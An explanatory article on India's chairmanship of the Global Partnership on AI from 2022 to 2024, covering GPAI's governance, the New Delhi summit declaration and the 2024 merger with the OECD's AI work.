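# India as chair of the Global Partnership on AI, 2022 to 2024

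## What was GPAI, and which chair did India take in November 2022?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a voluntary international body in which governments and independent experts work on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI). India and 14 other founding members launched it in June 2020. From the start it had close ties to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich countries that does not include India. The two joined their work on AI in July 2024.

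In November 2022 India took the post of Incoming Support Chair of GPAI, in which it assisted Japan for a year, though the Indian government announced that it was taking over the chair. India became Lead Chair in December 2023 and held that post through 2024. The two posts had different powers, and neither let its holder write rules for AI, which some in New Delhi had hoped to do.

### From a Canadian and French proposal to a partnership of 15

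On 7 June 2018, just before the G7 summit, Canada's then prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that they wanted to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel's mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was to produce reports and assessments at its members' request and to guide AI policy and the adoption of AI. Its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, according to *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary on GPAI's history from the Washington think tank Brookings.

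India came forward early as a possible participant, around the time of a G7 digital ministers' meeting in May 2019, along with Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France held it in 2019, when the leaders met at Biarritz. The Brookings commentary places each presidency a year too early, in 2017 and 2018.

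Every G7 country except the United States backed the proposal. The first Trump administration argued that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation. It changed course in May 2020, citing China. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies had to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties. According to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), he and his colleagues had also worked to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body".

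According to Brookings, Washington supported the OECD as host for GPAI's secretariat and suggested the OECD's AI principles as its foundation. Washington also disliked that the original name echoed the climate panel's, and the Brookings commentary links the name change to the US joining in 2020. That link may be slightly off, because in the French launch release, preserved in the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, G7 leaders acknowledge "the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence" at Biarritz in August 2019. Either the new name was adopted before the US joined, or the French applied it in hindsight.

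GPAI launched on 15 June 2020. The UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the founders as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They pledged to support AI consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values", and to close the gap between theory and practice through research and applied projects. The experts would work in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

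The founders based their definition of those values on the OECD AI Principles, the non-binding standards in the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. Under the principles, AI should serve inclusive growth, respect human rights and fairness, and be transparent, robust and safe, and the people who build and run it should be accountable for how it works. The Recommendation also advises governments on policies ranging from funding research to helping workers whose jobs AI displaces. Every GPAI member had to endorse the principles. A country that had not adhered to the Recommendation could instead endorse a word-for-word copy annexed to GPAI's rules, which kept membership open to countries outside the OECD.

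### Who decided what

GPAI's members approved a revised rulebook, the *Terms of Reference* (2022), in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. It limited what any chair could do. Membership created no legally binding rights or obligations, and GPAI was to concentrate on applying AI and putting the OECD AI Principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". National defence was outside its scope.

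The Council, where every member had a seat, held ultimate authority. Ministers met once a year as the Ministerial Council to admit new members, approve themes for the coming year and issue any public statements. Officials met at least three times a year as the Executive Council and had most of the practical control. They approved budgets and projects, appointed experts, and opened or closed working groups. Members voted only if one of them objected to a proposal, which then needed a two-thirds majority to pass.

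A Steering Committee linked governments to experts, with six seats for each. The three chairs of the Council each had a government seat, the Executive Council filled two more, and the sixth was for an emerging or developing country. The expert seats went to the experts' chair and to one person each from science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations.

The experts formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group, which had 150 members according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). More than half came from science. They served three-year terms without pay from GPAI, as individuals rather than as delegates of their countries. Their working groups proposed projects, the Steering Committee fitted these into a yearly work plan, and the Executive Council approved the plan. Each working group then carried out its own projects and took sole responsibility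 for the results.

The secretariat, at the OECD, served the Council and the Steering Committee but had no part in the substance of the experts' work. The experts had help from the Expert Support Centres, nationally funded institutes in Montreal and Paris. Japan proposed a third centre, in Tokyo, during 2023. Members were supposed to pay for the secretariat in equal shares, but the contributions were voluntary, which later caused trouble. Canada and France had historically provided the basic budget for projects. Brookings concludes that other members never felt they owned GPAI, because they saw its two founders as being in control.

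### Three chairs at a time

Three members led the Council at any one time, each serving a one-year term as Incoming Support Chair, Lead Chair or Outgoing Support Chair. Every year the Council elected a new Incoming Support Chair by simple majority, and that country became Lead Chair the next year and Outgoing Support Chair the year after.

The Lead Chair presided over the Council, normally hosted the ministers and the annual summit, and took the leading role in representing members externally, under the Executive Council's guidance. It could call extra meetings of officials, and it co-chaired the Steering Committee with the head of the expert group. It had no veto, and the terms gave it no power to commit the other members to anything.

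The Incoming Support Chair assisted and sat on the Steering Committee. Its one distinct power was to propose the themes that the experts would take up the following year. It had to consult the other two chairs and build on the experts' suggestions. Officials then settled a final proposal, and ministers approved it. The Outgoing Support Chair kept its Steering Committee seat and gave advice.

### The post India won

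India's Ministry of Electronics and IT announced the country's election on 20 November 2022. The ministry's statement, on which Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022) is based, said India would take over the chair for 2022-23 in a "symbolic takeover from France, which is the outgoing Council Chair". Readers understandably concluded that India was now running GPAI. *India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI* (2023), a commentary from the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, describes India as already "the head of GPAI" and says it has the chance to lead a binding international agreement on AI.

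Yet further down in the same statement, the ministry correctly named Japan as Lead Chair, France as outgoing chair and India as incoming chair. In the Tokyo declaration, GPAI's ministers (2022) welcomed "the election of India as Incoming Chair for 2023" and referred to Japan as "Lead Chair for 2023". The host government's account, *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also describes Japan as chairing GPAI for one year from November 2022.

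The confusion probably comes from the rotation. Before the Tokyo summit, Canada was the outgoing chair, France led, and Japan was the incoming chair. At the summit, Canada left the trio, Japan took over the lead from France, and India replaced Japan as incoming chair. France became the "outgoing" chair, which in ordinary English suggests somebody handing over to a successor.

The timing of the summits adds to the confusion, because a Lead Chair hosts its summit on the first day of its term. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who co-chaired the Steering Committee, explained this at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in October 2023 (transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI*, 2023). Japan took the lead from France in Tokyo, and India took it from Japan in New Delhi thirteen months later. By then, Indian sources described India's role more exactly. On the eve of the New Delhi summit, the prime minister's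 website, PM India (2023), described India as "current incoming Support Chair" and as Lead Chair for 2024. Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a government web page, gives matching years.

| Date | India's position in GPAI |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2020 | Founding member |
| 21–22 November 2022 | Becomes Incoming Support Chair at the Tokyo summit, as Japan becomes Lead Chair |
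| 12–14 December 2023 | Hosts the New Delhi summit and becomes Lead Chair |
| To the end of 2024 | Lead Chair |

India won the election with more than two-thirds of first-preference votes, according to the ministry. Canada and the United States came next and took the two additional government seats on the Steering Committee. The ministry's statement counted five government seats in all, but the terms that members approved two days later include a sixth, for an emerging or developing country.

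The Tokyo summit also admitted Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye, which raised GPAI's membership from 25 to 29. GPAI's ministers issued their first declaration at the summit, a short text in which they reaffirmed the OECD AI Principles, opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI, and welcomed more money from members for the secretariat and for a proposed pooled fund for projects. Even with the new members, the Observer Research Foundation counted only four from the Global South: Argentina, Brazil, India and Senegal.

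### What India asked for, and what it did in 2023

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, addressed the Tokyo summit by video link. He promised to work with other members on a framework for using AI for the good of citizens and consumers, with "adequate guardrails to prevent misuse and user harm", according to the ministry's release, reproduced in Indian Bureaucracy's *India takes over as Council Chair of Global Partnership on AI*. *Work together on framework to prevent user harm* (Singal, 2022) reports that at the closing session he encouraged members to think about "a common framework of rules and guidelines about data governance", and about safety and trust on the internet as much as in AI. He also wanted a common framework for building AI skills, and joint research projects with centres of excellence in member countries.

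Skills and joint research fitted GPAI's remit, but common rules did not, at least on a plain reading of the terms that members approved that same day. GPAI had been divided since its founding over whether it should work on rules. According to Brookings, experts had joined under the impression that they would make policy recommendations, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments should set norms in other forums. On paper, those governments had prevailed before India made its request.

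On 1 December 2022, India also assumed the presidency of the G20, the much more prominent forum of the world's largest economies. Indian statements often mentioned the two posts together, which made the GPAI post sound more important than it was. India presided over the G20 immediately, but in GPAI it first had to assist Japan for a year.

Much of India's assistance consisted of holding meetings. It planned a series of "convenings" at which GPAI's working groups could present their projects to a wider audience, and held the first on 1 June 2023. By October there had been three, on data governance, on innovation and commercialisation, and on responsible AI, and a fourth, on the future of work, was due shortly. Kavita Bhatia, an official at the electronics ministry, told the Internet Governance Forum that the aim was to bring members and experts closer together and to hear what industry wanted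 from GPAI.

GPAI held an Innovation Workshop in Montreal on 25 and 26 September 2023, where 80 people from 18 countries proposed 44 initiatives for its future programme. The workshop was not India's work. The Montreal support centre had suggested one in previous years, and Inma Martinez, who chaired the expert group, wrote in its annual report that the workshop took place because the experts and the support centres "fought hard for it". One of the ideas, coordinating access to computing power, was close to what India wanted, but it still needed a member willing to pay for it.

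The year's most urgent work also came from others. After the release of ChatGPT, American representatives in GPAI pressed for a quick analysis of generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content. The experts held a town hall on it in May 2023. The G7, under Japan's presidency, then called on GPAI to support its Hiroshima process on advanced AI with practical projects.

India's officials presented their own plans at the October forum, in a session their ministry had applied for. Bhatia wanted GPAI to have an independent identity and to become the point of contact for information, standards and frameworks on AI, as the World Health Organization (WHO) is in health. She also wanted more members, and fairer access to computing power, data and algorithms for countries that lack them. The comparison with the WHO was weak, because the WHO was established by treaty and has its own staff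 and budget, while GPAI relied on voluntary contributions and on the OECD for its secretariat.

Sharing resources was closer to what GPAI could do. According to the forum's rough transcript, IGF (2023), Abhishek Singh, the head of the state-run Digital India Corporation, told the same session that one theme of India's presidency was "collaborative AI". He asked whether members might share computing infrastructure and datasets for research. Proposing themes was the one distinct power that India had as chair. Under GPAI's rules, the ministers then chose the themes, and their next meeting was in New Delhi that December.

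## What did the New Delhi summit of December 2023 agree?

At the New Delhi summit, GPAI's ministers approved a 14-paragraph declaration. They backed India's plan to widen access to computing power and data, made sustainable agriculture a new theme for GPAI, and said they wanted more low- and middle-income countries to join. They did not take up the global framework on AI that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called for the day before. The declaration includes no funding amounts or deadlines.

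### Three days at Bharat Mandapam

The summit ran from 12 to 14 December 2023 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. The Indian government counted more than 22,000 participants at about 30 sessions, according to its closing release (*Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!*, India Education Diary, 2023). More than 15,000 of them took part online, which leaves about 7,000 in person. More than 100 start-ups showed their products at an expo.

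Most of the programme was separate from GPAI's own business. The agenda (GPAI, 2023) lists 26 numbered side events, on subjects from health care to neurotechnology, and nine more organised by GPAI's experts. Members took their decisions in closed meetings of the Executive Council, where officials met on the evening of 12 December, and the Ministerial Council, where ministers met the next afternoon. At a "Pitch Fest" on the second day, the experts presented their projects to donor organisations, a sign that they could count on little support from member governments.

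The government's release lists ten "major outcomes", but only the first, the declaration, was an agreement between members. The second was Modi's call for a framework, and several others concerned India's own standing, such as "India Shines as Global Hub for AI Innovation".

### What Modi asked for

In his opening speech on 12 December, published by PM India, Modi said that AI could be the most important tool of development in the 21st century and could also play the greatest part in destroying it. He worried about deepfakes, cyberattacks, data theft and terrorists with AI-equipped weapons. He argued that countries should create a "global framework for the ethical use of AI", since they already have agreements and protocols on other international issues. The framework would include protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools" (frontier tools are the most capable ones).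 He wanted countries to finish it "within a given time limit", but did not give a date or say which body should write it.

The government's summary of the speech, PMINDIA's *In India, we are witnessing an AI innovation spirit*, refers to "testing and development", while the full text refers to testing and deployment. Rules on development would reach much further into the work of AI companies than rules on deployment.

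Modi also asked how much testing a tool needs before it goes on the market, and whether a software watermark could identify AI-generated content so that people would know its limits. Deepfakes were a current concern in India. A deepfake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna had gone viral in November, and parliamentary elections were due in 2024, as Gateway House's *New Delhi's quest for AI collaboration* (2023) notes.

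He also asked whether an audit could sort AI tools into red, yellow and green according to their capabilities. He addressed this question to experts in India's central and state governments, between questions about training AI on government data and protecting employment. It was a suggestion for domestic policy, so its absence from an international declaration is unsurprising.

### How the ministers reached a text

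India was still negotiating the declaration on the eve of the summit. On 11 December, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told reporters that the declaration would advance talks on global regulatory frameworks, according to *India seeks consensus in GPAI Summit talks* (Das, 2023). He also wanted it to promote a model similar to digital public infrastructure (shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which governments and companies can build services). The final text does not mention such a model. This omission is the clearest public sign that India wanted something in the declaration and did not get it, though the reason is unclear.

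The agenda allowed three hours for the ministers' meeting on 13 December, from 15:00 to 18:00, but it overran. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state who had spoken for India in Tokyo, said it took four and a half hours, according to *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), a Press Trust of India report in Rediff Money. *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* (Jain, 2023) gives four hours, and Business Today's *GPAI member countries unanimously adopt New Delhi declaration on AI* (2023) gives about five.

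None of the three reported a dispute over wording, and the meeting's length is weak evidence of one, because GPAI had other difficult matters to settle. The agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to expire that month. Members had failed to negotiate a replacement and supported a six-month extension, according to a GPAI concept note (2024). Lokmat Times' *AI has many use cases but safety is key* (2023) reports that Jonathan Camrose, the UK's minister for AI, said on the day of the meeting that GPAI's "machinery" might need "a little bit of adjustment".

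Chandrasekhar stressed that the 29 members had adopted the declaration unanimously. That was normal for GPAI, where members voted only if one objected. Business Today's count of 28 countries is also correct, since the 29th member is the European Union.

### What the ministers agreed

GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) begins by reaffirming the ministers' commitment to the OECD AI Principles. The ministers then said they would keep working "within our respective jurisdictions" towards safe, secure and trustworthy AI, using regulations, policies and standards "as appropriate". Each government would therefore continue to make its own rules, and none took on a new duty to the others.

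GPAI members listed the risks of AI as false and misleading information, unemployment, opaque or unfair systems, and threats to human rights, democratic values, personal data and intellectual property. They also agreed that societies need fair access to resources to build competitive AI. GPAI would contribute applied projects, including work on generative AI.

**Shared resources.** India's main proposal was "Collaborative AI for Global Partnership", or "collaborative AI" for short. A side event on the first day discussed how governments could pool resources through bodies such as GPAI, and how large companies that supply computing power could help. Modi said in his speech that India would soon launch a national AI mission to build computing capacity for start-ups and researchers. Sharing across borders would be harder. Kavita Bhatia of the IT ministry said on a panel that day, according to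 The Hindu, that fairer access to computing also raises the question of how to bring in the data and who owns it.

In the declaration, the ministers supported "the intention of India, as Lead Chair for 2024" to promote fair access to computing, high-quality datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds (environments for trying out new systems). India would do this by supporting projects, which would have to comply with intellectual property and data protection law. No government offered computing time, data or money. Unlike the Tokyo declaration, the New Delhi text did not welcome extra contributions or a pooled fund.

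The proposal was also for partnership "among GPAI Members", which left out most of the countries that lack computing power. Only four of the 29 members were from the Global South. Before the summit, Sharma and Ramann (2023) had urged India to use the chair to promote responsible and inclusive AI for the Global South, in *AI for All, Beyond the Global North*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India. The paragraph was still useful to India, because a Lead Chair could not commit other members to anything, and a statement of support from all their ministers was about as much as it could hope for at the start of its year.

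The summit's most definite decision was to make AI for sustainable agriculture a "new thematic priority". The ministers wanted applications that raise production, improve soil, help farming withstand drought and floods, and include workers in the supply chain. India was responsible for proposing themes that year, so it presumably proposed this one. The decision gave the partnership's experts a subject to work on but no budget.

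**Poorer countries.** The ministers supported developing skills, infrastructure, policies, "risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms", including in low and middle-income countries. They also promised to seek a more diverse membership, with a focus on those countries, but named no candidates, set no target and still required members to share GPAI's values. Senegal joined the Steering Committee immediately, according to Jain and the Press Trust of India, probably taking the seat that GPAI's rules reserved for an emerging or developing country.

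**GPAI's identity.** The ministers said they were dedicated to strengthening GPAI's "independent and unique identity" and to positioning it as a "nodal initiative" in global cooperation on AI. In Indian official English, a nodal body is the one that leads and coordinates work on a subject. The ministers' position was close to what Bhatia had asked for at the Internet Governance Forum in October. They listed the OECD with the G7, the G20 and UNESCO among the "other" forums that GPAI should engage with, although the OECD housed GPAI's secretariat. They did not say how GPAI would become more independent or who would pay for it.

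### How officials and the press described the declaration

Many people first learned of the declaration from Chandrasekhar's briefing. Jain's newspaper, the Deccan Herald, could not get the text before publishing its report, and Gateway House, a Mumbai think tank, still described it as unpublished on 21 December. Some reporters had the text by the evening of 13 December, when the Press Trust of India quoted a passage from it.

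The ministers chose only agriculture as a new theme, and the declaration does not mention health care. Chandrasekhar, however, said that partner countries would create applications of AI "in healthcare, agriculture and many other areas", and the government's closing release has almost the same sentence. Health care was also the subject of a side event on the first day, and Modi and Vaishnaw both discussed it in their speeches.

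The claim about a global framework was a bigger exaggeration. The Press Trust of India opened its report by saying that members had pledged to "create a global governance framework for safe and trusted AI". In the declaration, the ministers came closest to this by supporting risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms, which could just as well be national. Vajiram & Ravi's *The GPAI New Delhi declaration attempts to find a balance between innovation*, a summary for exam candidates, lists the values on which it says the declaration would base a global framework. The declaration includes those values but connects them with the OECD AI Principles. The government's release was more careful than the press, crediting the call for a framework to Modi and listing it separately from the declaration.

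Jain and the Press Trust of India also reported that, in the following months, members would draw up broad principles and guardrails for AI and might then hold a mid-term meeting to discuss them. In Jain's account, a task force or smaller group would draw them up. The ministers put none of this plan in the declaration, though they may well have discussed it in their closed session.

### Comparison with the Bletchley Declaration

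Six weeks before the New Delhi summit, India joined 27 other countries and the European Union in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), issued at a meeting hosted by the United Kingdom. Chandrasekhar said afterwards that India would build on it at the GPAI summit (Das, 2023, *Don't demonize AI, says minister after UK summit*). The New Delhi agenda included an invitation-only session on Bletchley's outcomes. In the New Delhi declaration, the ministers acknowledged GPAI's contribution to Bletchley and to the G7's and G20's statements on AI, but they left out most of what the Bletchley countries had said about advanced AI.

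| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | New Delhi, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced AI | Could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Could bring growth, innovation and jobs, with risks to mitigate |
| Specific dangers | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, loss of control, disinformation | Disinformation, unemployment, threats to rights and democratic values |
| Safety testing | A particular responsibility of companies that develop frontier AI | Absent |
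| Intellectual property | Absent | Among the listed concerns |
| Poorer countries | Help with building capacity | The same, and support for India's plan on computing and data |
| Next steps | Research network on frontier safety, another meeting in 2024 | Projects under India's chairmanship, work on agriculture |

Several Indian commentators thought that New Delhi had found a better balance than Bletchley. Vajiram & Ravi's summary contrasts the New Delhi declaration, which supports innovation while dealing with harms, with the Bletchley declaration, which puts safety first. Gateway House quotes an expert who makes a similar point, and Abhishek Sharma, in *India's Bet on AI*, a commentary for the Centre for Air Power Studies, credits the summit with "a different perspective".

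This argument has some merit. Unemployment and a lack of computing power are pressing concerns for countries that will not build frontier models, and the Bletchley countries did not address either directly. GPAI's remit was applied projects, and the Bletchley countries already planned to meet again, so a second text on frontier safety might have duplicated their work. GPAI was also a poor place to agree on tests for the most powerful systems because China, which attended Bletchley, was not a member.

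But the contrast depends on a selective reading of the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration began with AI's "enormous global opportunities", recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and welcomed policies to help developing countries. Several developing countries outside GPAI also signed it, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia. It covered AI's benefits and severe risks, whereas the GPAI ministers covered the benefits and the more familiar risks.

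The New Delhi declaration added very little on advanced AI. This is unlikely to be because members disagreed about whether the dangers were real, since 18 of GPAI's 29 members, including India, had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The day before members' ministers approved the New Delhi declaration, Modi had called for protocols on frontier AI tools and warned of terrorists using AI, but the declaration covered neither subject.

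## Why and how was GPAI joined to the OECD's AI work in 2024?

In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD's AI policy work merged to form the integrated partnership, which kept GPAI's name and has its secretariat at the OECD. GPAI's members chose this after they failed to agree on new terms for the OECD to host their secretariat. India presented the outcome as a success of its chairmanship. India gained a veto and a lower fee, but GPAI's budget and procedures became subject to the rules of the OECD, of which India is not a member.

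### A deadline at the end of June

In 2023, members had failed to replace GPAI's hosting agreement, a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD. Its extension ran to 30 June 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is a concept note that GPAI's secretariat (2024) completed on 26 June 2024, though it does not explain why the 2023 talks had failed.

At the New Delhi summit in December 2023, officials and ministers welcomed a proposal from "the Chair" for a small working group on GPAI's future. The group began with 18 members and met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it offered the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its governance system and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name.

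The officials on the Executive Council chose the joint body at that meeting. They asked the working group to fill in the details so that it would keep GPAI's identity and brand, include more countries, serve the members' needs and make it easy to work with experts.

The note gives no reason for rejecting a secretariat elsewhere, but lack of time was probably a large part of it. A GPAI outside the OECD would have needed a new host, staff and budget within 16 weeks, and members had just failed to agree on terms with the host they already had. The joint body would instead be funded through the OECD's existing rules, so members would not need another memorandum to pay for it.

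On 4 June the Executive Council approved the plan on condition that the secretariat clarify the role of the Expert Support Centres. One member, which the note does not name, then asked for more detail on members' equal standing and on oversight of the budget. Officials approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement ended, to comment in writing. Ministers who did not respond were counted as approving the text.

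The ministers therefore had little left to decide when they met. India had offered to host an extra Council meeting in July, and Jitin Prasada, its minister of state for electronics and IT, chaired it at Bharat Mandapam on 3 July. *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, credits the consensus to "extensive discussions and deliberations". Most of those must have taken place earlier, because the plan annexed to the ministers' declaration was the same one that officials had approved a week before.

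### What India argued for

It is unclear which country proposed the working group. India is more likely than Japan, because it had taken over as Lead Chair by the time officials and ministers met. But Japan had led GPAI during the failed negotiations and could have prepared the proposal before handing over the chair.

India's position in the working group is not public either. In October 2023 Kavita Bhatia of the IT ministry said that India wanted GPAI to have an independent identity, and a secretariat outside the OECD was closer to that aim. India may have argued for one and lost. Or it may have cared more about GPAI's name and standing than about where its staff worked, and so found the joint body acceptable. Keeping GPAI's identity was first on the list of priorities that officials agreed in March, but the secretariat attributed the list to members as a whole.

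India could also have been the member that asked in June for more detail on equal standing. The issue mattered most to the six members outside the OECD, so the other five (Argentina, Brazil, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) had the same reason to ask.

In GPAI's (2024) official report on the July summit, S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, calls the consensus a significant achievement for GPAI. His colleague Abhishek Singh writes that India was working closely with the OECD, the global south and GPAI's members on the body's future. The press office went further and said the consensus "underscores India's leadership in the global AI discourse". The evidence supports only the narrower claim that India chaired GPAI while members settled its future, hosted the announcement, and may have proposed the group that drew up the plan.

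### The argument for joining the OECD

Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote the Brookings commentary on GPAI's history, makes the most detailed public case for joining GPAI to the OECD's AI work. He has an interest in the matter because he is a former OECD director for science, technology and innovation whose directorate hosted GPAI, according to his Brookings profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*.

Wyckoff thinks GPAI had three weaknesses: control by its two founders, unstable funding and an unclear mission. The support centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the experts' working groups, so Canada and France in effect organised all the substantive work. Neither the other countries nor the OECD had a clear way to contribute. This arrangement also made it harder to raise money, because governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's institute. GPAI had attracted members by suggesting that contributions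 would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, and the resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover.

Wyckoff argues that disagreement over whether GPAI's experts should make policy left them frustrated and with few useful results. Meanwhile, the OECD's expert network helped produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents.

The failed hosting talks support his view of GPAI's finances. His judgement of the experts' work is harder to accept on his word alone, because he compares it with the output of the directorate he used to run. He credits GPAI with nearly doubling its membership in four years, which he calls its most demonstrable success.

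Independence would probably have been expensive. Each member's contribution to the secretariat was EUR 54,000 a year, which would have raised about EUR 1.57 million, or roughly $1.7 million, if all 29 had paid. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. To reach even the lower figure, each GPAI member would have had to pay about three times as much. The comparison is rough because Canada, France and later Japan funded their support centres separately.

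In the integrated partnership, the OECD's core budget pays for most of the secretariat. Members that do not contribute to that budget pay a fee, initially set at EUR 20,000 a year. The six countries outside the OECD would therefore pay a total of EUR 120,000 a year, less than a tenth of what GPAI could have raised before. The concept note does not specify whether the EU, which takes part in the OECD but is not one of its 38 members, would also pay the fee. Joining the OECD's work made GPAI's finances more secure mainly by passing the cost to governments that were already funding the OECD.

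### The new rules

The integrated partnership began with 44 countries and the EU. GPAI had 28 member countries besides the EU, and the integration added the 16 OECD countries that had not joined GPAI.

| Subject | GPAI until mid-2024 | Integrated partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Two-thirds vote if a member objected | Consensus |
| Ministers | Ministerial Council | Council, normally once a year |
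| Officials | Executive Council, at least three meetings a year | Plenary, at least two meetings a year |
| Link with experts | Steering Committee, with six government and six expert seats | Steering Group, which prepares proposals but takes no decisions |
| Experts | Multistakeholder Expert Group, with three-year terms | One community, merged with the OECD's network, with no time limits |

The Plenary holds most of the power. It sets the programme of work and the budget, decides on new members and approves publications. Business, trade unions, civil society, the technical community, the support centres and the heads of the expert groups can speak there as observers. The Plenary also discusses AI policy and can approve guidance and frameworks, a wider remit than GPAI had before.

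The experts' working groups were no longer solely responsible for results. For a report in the integrated partnership, OECD staff draft an outline with the relevant experts and take it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary for comments. The staff then write the full text in consultation with the experts. The Plenary must approve the text before it can appear with the GPAI and OECD logos.

Experts who want to work outside the official programme can use a separate brand that is affiliated with GPAI but visibly different. They have to tell the members, who have three weeks to comment, and they cannot use GPAI's budget. The support centres could do this for projects such as a proposed lab, incubator and academy. This arrangement probably addresses the concern that officials raised about the centres on 4 June.

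### Did GPAI lose its independence?

Seven months earlier, ministers had pledged that GPAI would have an independent identity. That pledge is hard to reconcile with a body that operates under the OECD's rules of procedure and gets most of its budget from OECD countries.

Two of GPAI's leading figures had also praised the features that the union weakened. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in October 2023, Yoichi Iida of Japan said that GPAI's strength and uniqueness lay in its experts and their projects, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Inma Martinez, who chaired the expert group, valued its decentralised structure and its mandate to produce solutions "that go beyond policy". Under the new process, OECD staff write the reports and governments have the final word.

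Both were speaking before the union, however, and public objections to it from GPAI's experts or members are hard to find. Governments described it in different terms. The OECD (2024) announced that it and GPAI were "joining forces". The Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* repeats much of the OECD's announcement almost word for word, but its opening sentence says GPAI "merged with" the OECD. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which supported the change, wrote that members had agreed "to integrate GPAI into the OECD structure". Slovenia and Australia were founding members of GPAI, and neither treated the loss of a separate organisation as a problem.

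GPAI also had less independence to lose than the 2023 declaration implied. It had relied on the OECD for its secretariat and principles since 2020, and on Canada and France for much of its work. A member with no special position in either arrangement could reasonably prefer a body where every government had a veto.

### What "equal footing" meant

Countries outside the OECD were promised that they would take part on an "equal footing". The concept note defines this as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership, including discussions, decisions, the programme of work and the admission of members. Any member country can provide the chair, and the OECD was making arrangements to let nationals of every member compete for jobs in the secretariat. Members can also agree on their own working methods.

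This promise has some force because decisions are made by consensus. India can now block a budget, a new member or a report, but so can any other government, which makes it harder for India to get its own proposals through. In July 2024 GPAI's ministers reaffirmed UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. According to the meeting record (GPAI, 2025), when somebody suggested mentioning it in that December's declaration, the chair replied that members were "not fully aligned" on this. The declaration did not mention it.

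The partnership's members are least equal in decisions about money. The partnership approves its own budget, which then becomes part of the overall budget adopted by the OECD's members. India can object to the partnership's spending plans, but it has no vote on the overall budget, which provides most of the money. The partnership's activities are also subject to OECD financial regulations and data protection rules, which India, as a non-member of the OECD, had no part in writing.

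The union also reduced the share of non-OECD countries in GPAI, from six of 28 (21 per cent) to six of 44 (14 per cent). Wyckoff counts the union as a gain in diversity because it added six countries to the OECD's work on AI. That is true for the OECD, but the 16 countries that joined GPAI were Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and 13 European countries, with none from Africa or Asia.

The temporary Steering Group for the rest of 2024 combined the governments on GPAI's Steering Committee with those that led the OECD's working party on AI governance. Of its 16 members, counting the EU, only India and Serbia were outside the OECD. The concept note's list of members does not include Senegal. Unlike GPAI's old terms, the plan for the new Steering Group reserves no seat for an emerging or developing country.

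New members need the consent of all existing members. The concept note gives adherence to the OECD Recommendation on AI as an example of a condition they might have to meet. Under the note, existing members can instead endorse a copy of the principles, as GPAI previously allowed, but the note does not mention this option for new members.

### The 2024 declaration

The ministers announced the union in a 19-paragraph declaration, GPAI's second in New Delhi, which is mostly about the new body. GPAI's ministers (2024) call on other countries to join, whether or not they belong to GPAI or the OECD, and promise that all members will take part equally, "without distinction or disparities".

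GPAI's members recalled that in 2023 they had "stated" their dedication to an independent identity for GPAI, but they reaffirmed only their commitment to a more diverse membership. This wording let India keep its phrase in the text without anyone repeating the pledge of independence.

The list of risks is longer than in the 2023 declaration. The ministers now referred to "particularly advanced AI systems", risks to safety and security, and possible malicious uses. These were close to the dangers that Modi had raised in December, which the ministers had left out at the time. They added harm to children, damage to the environment, the lack of a level playing field and widening digital divides. They also replaced unemployment, which they had named in 2023, with "transforming the future of work".

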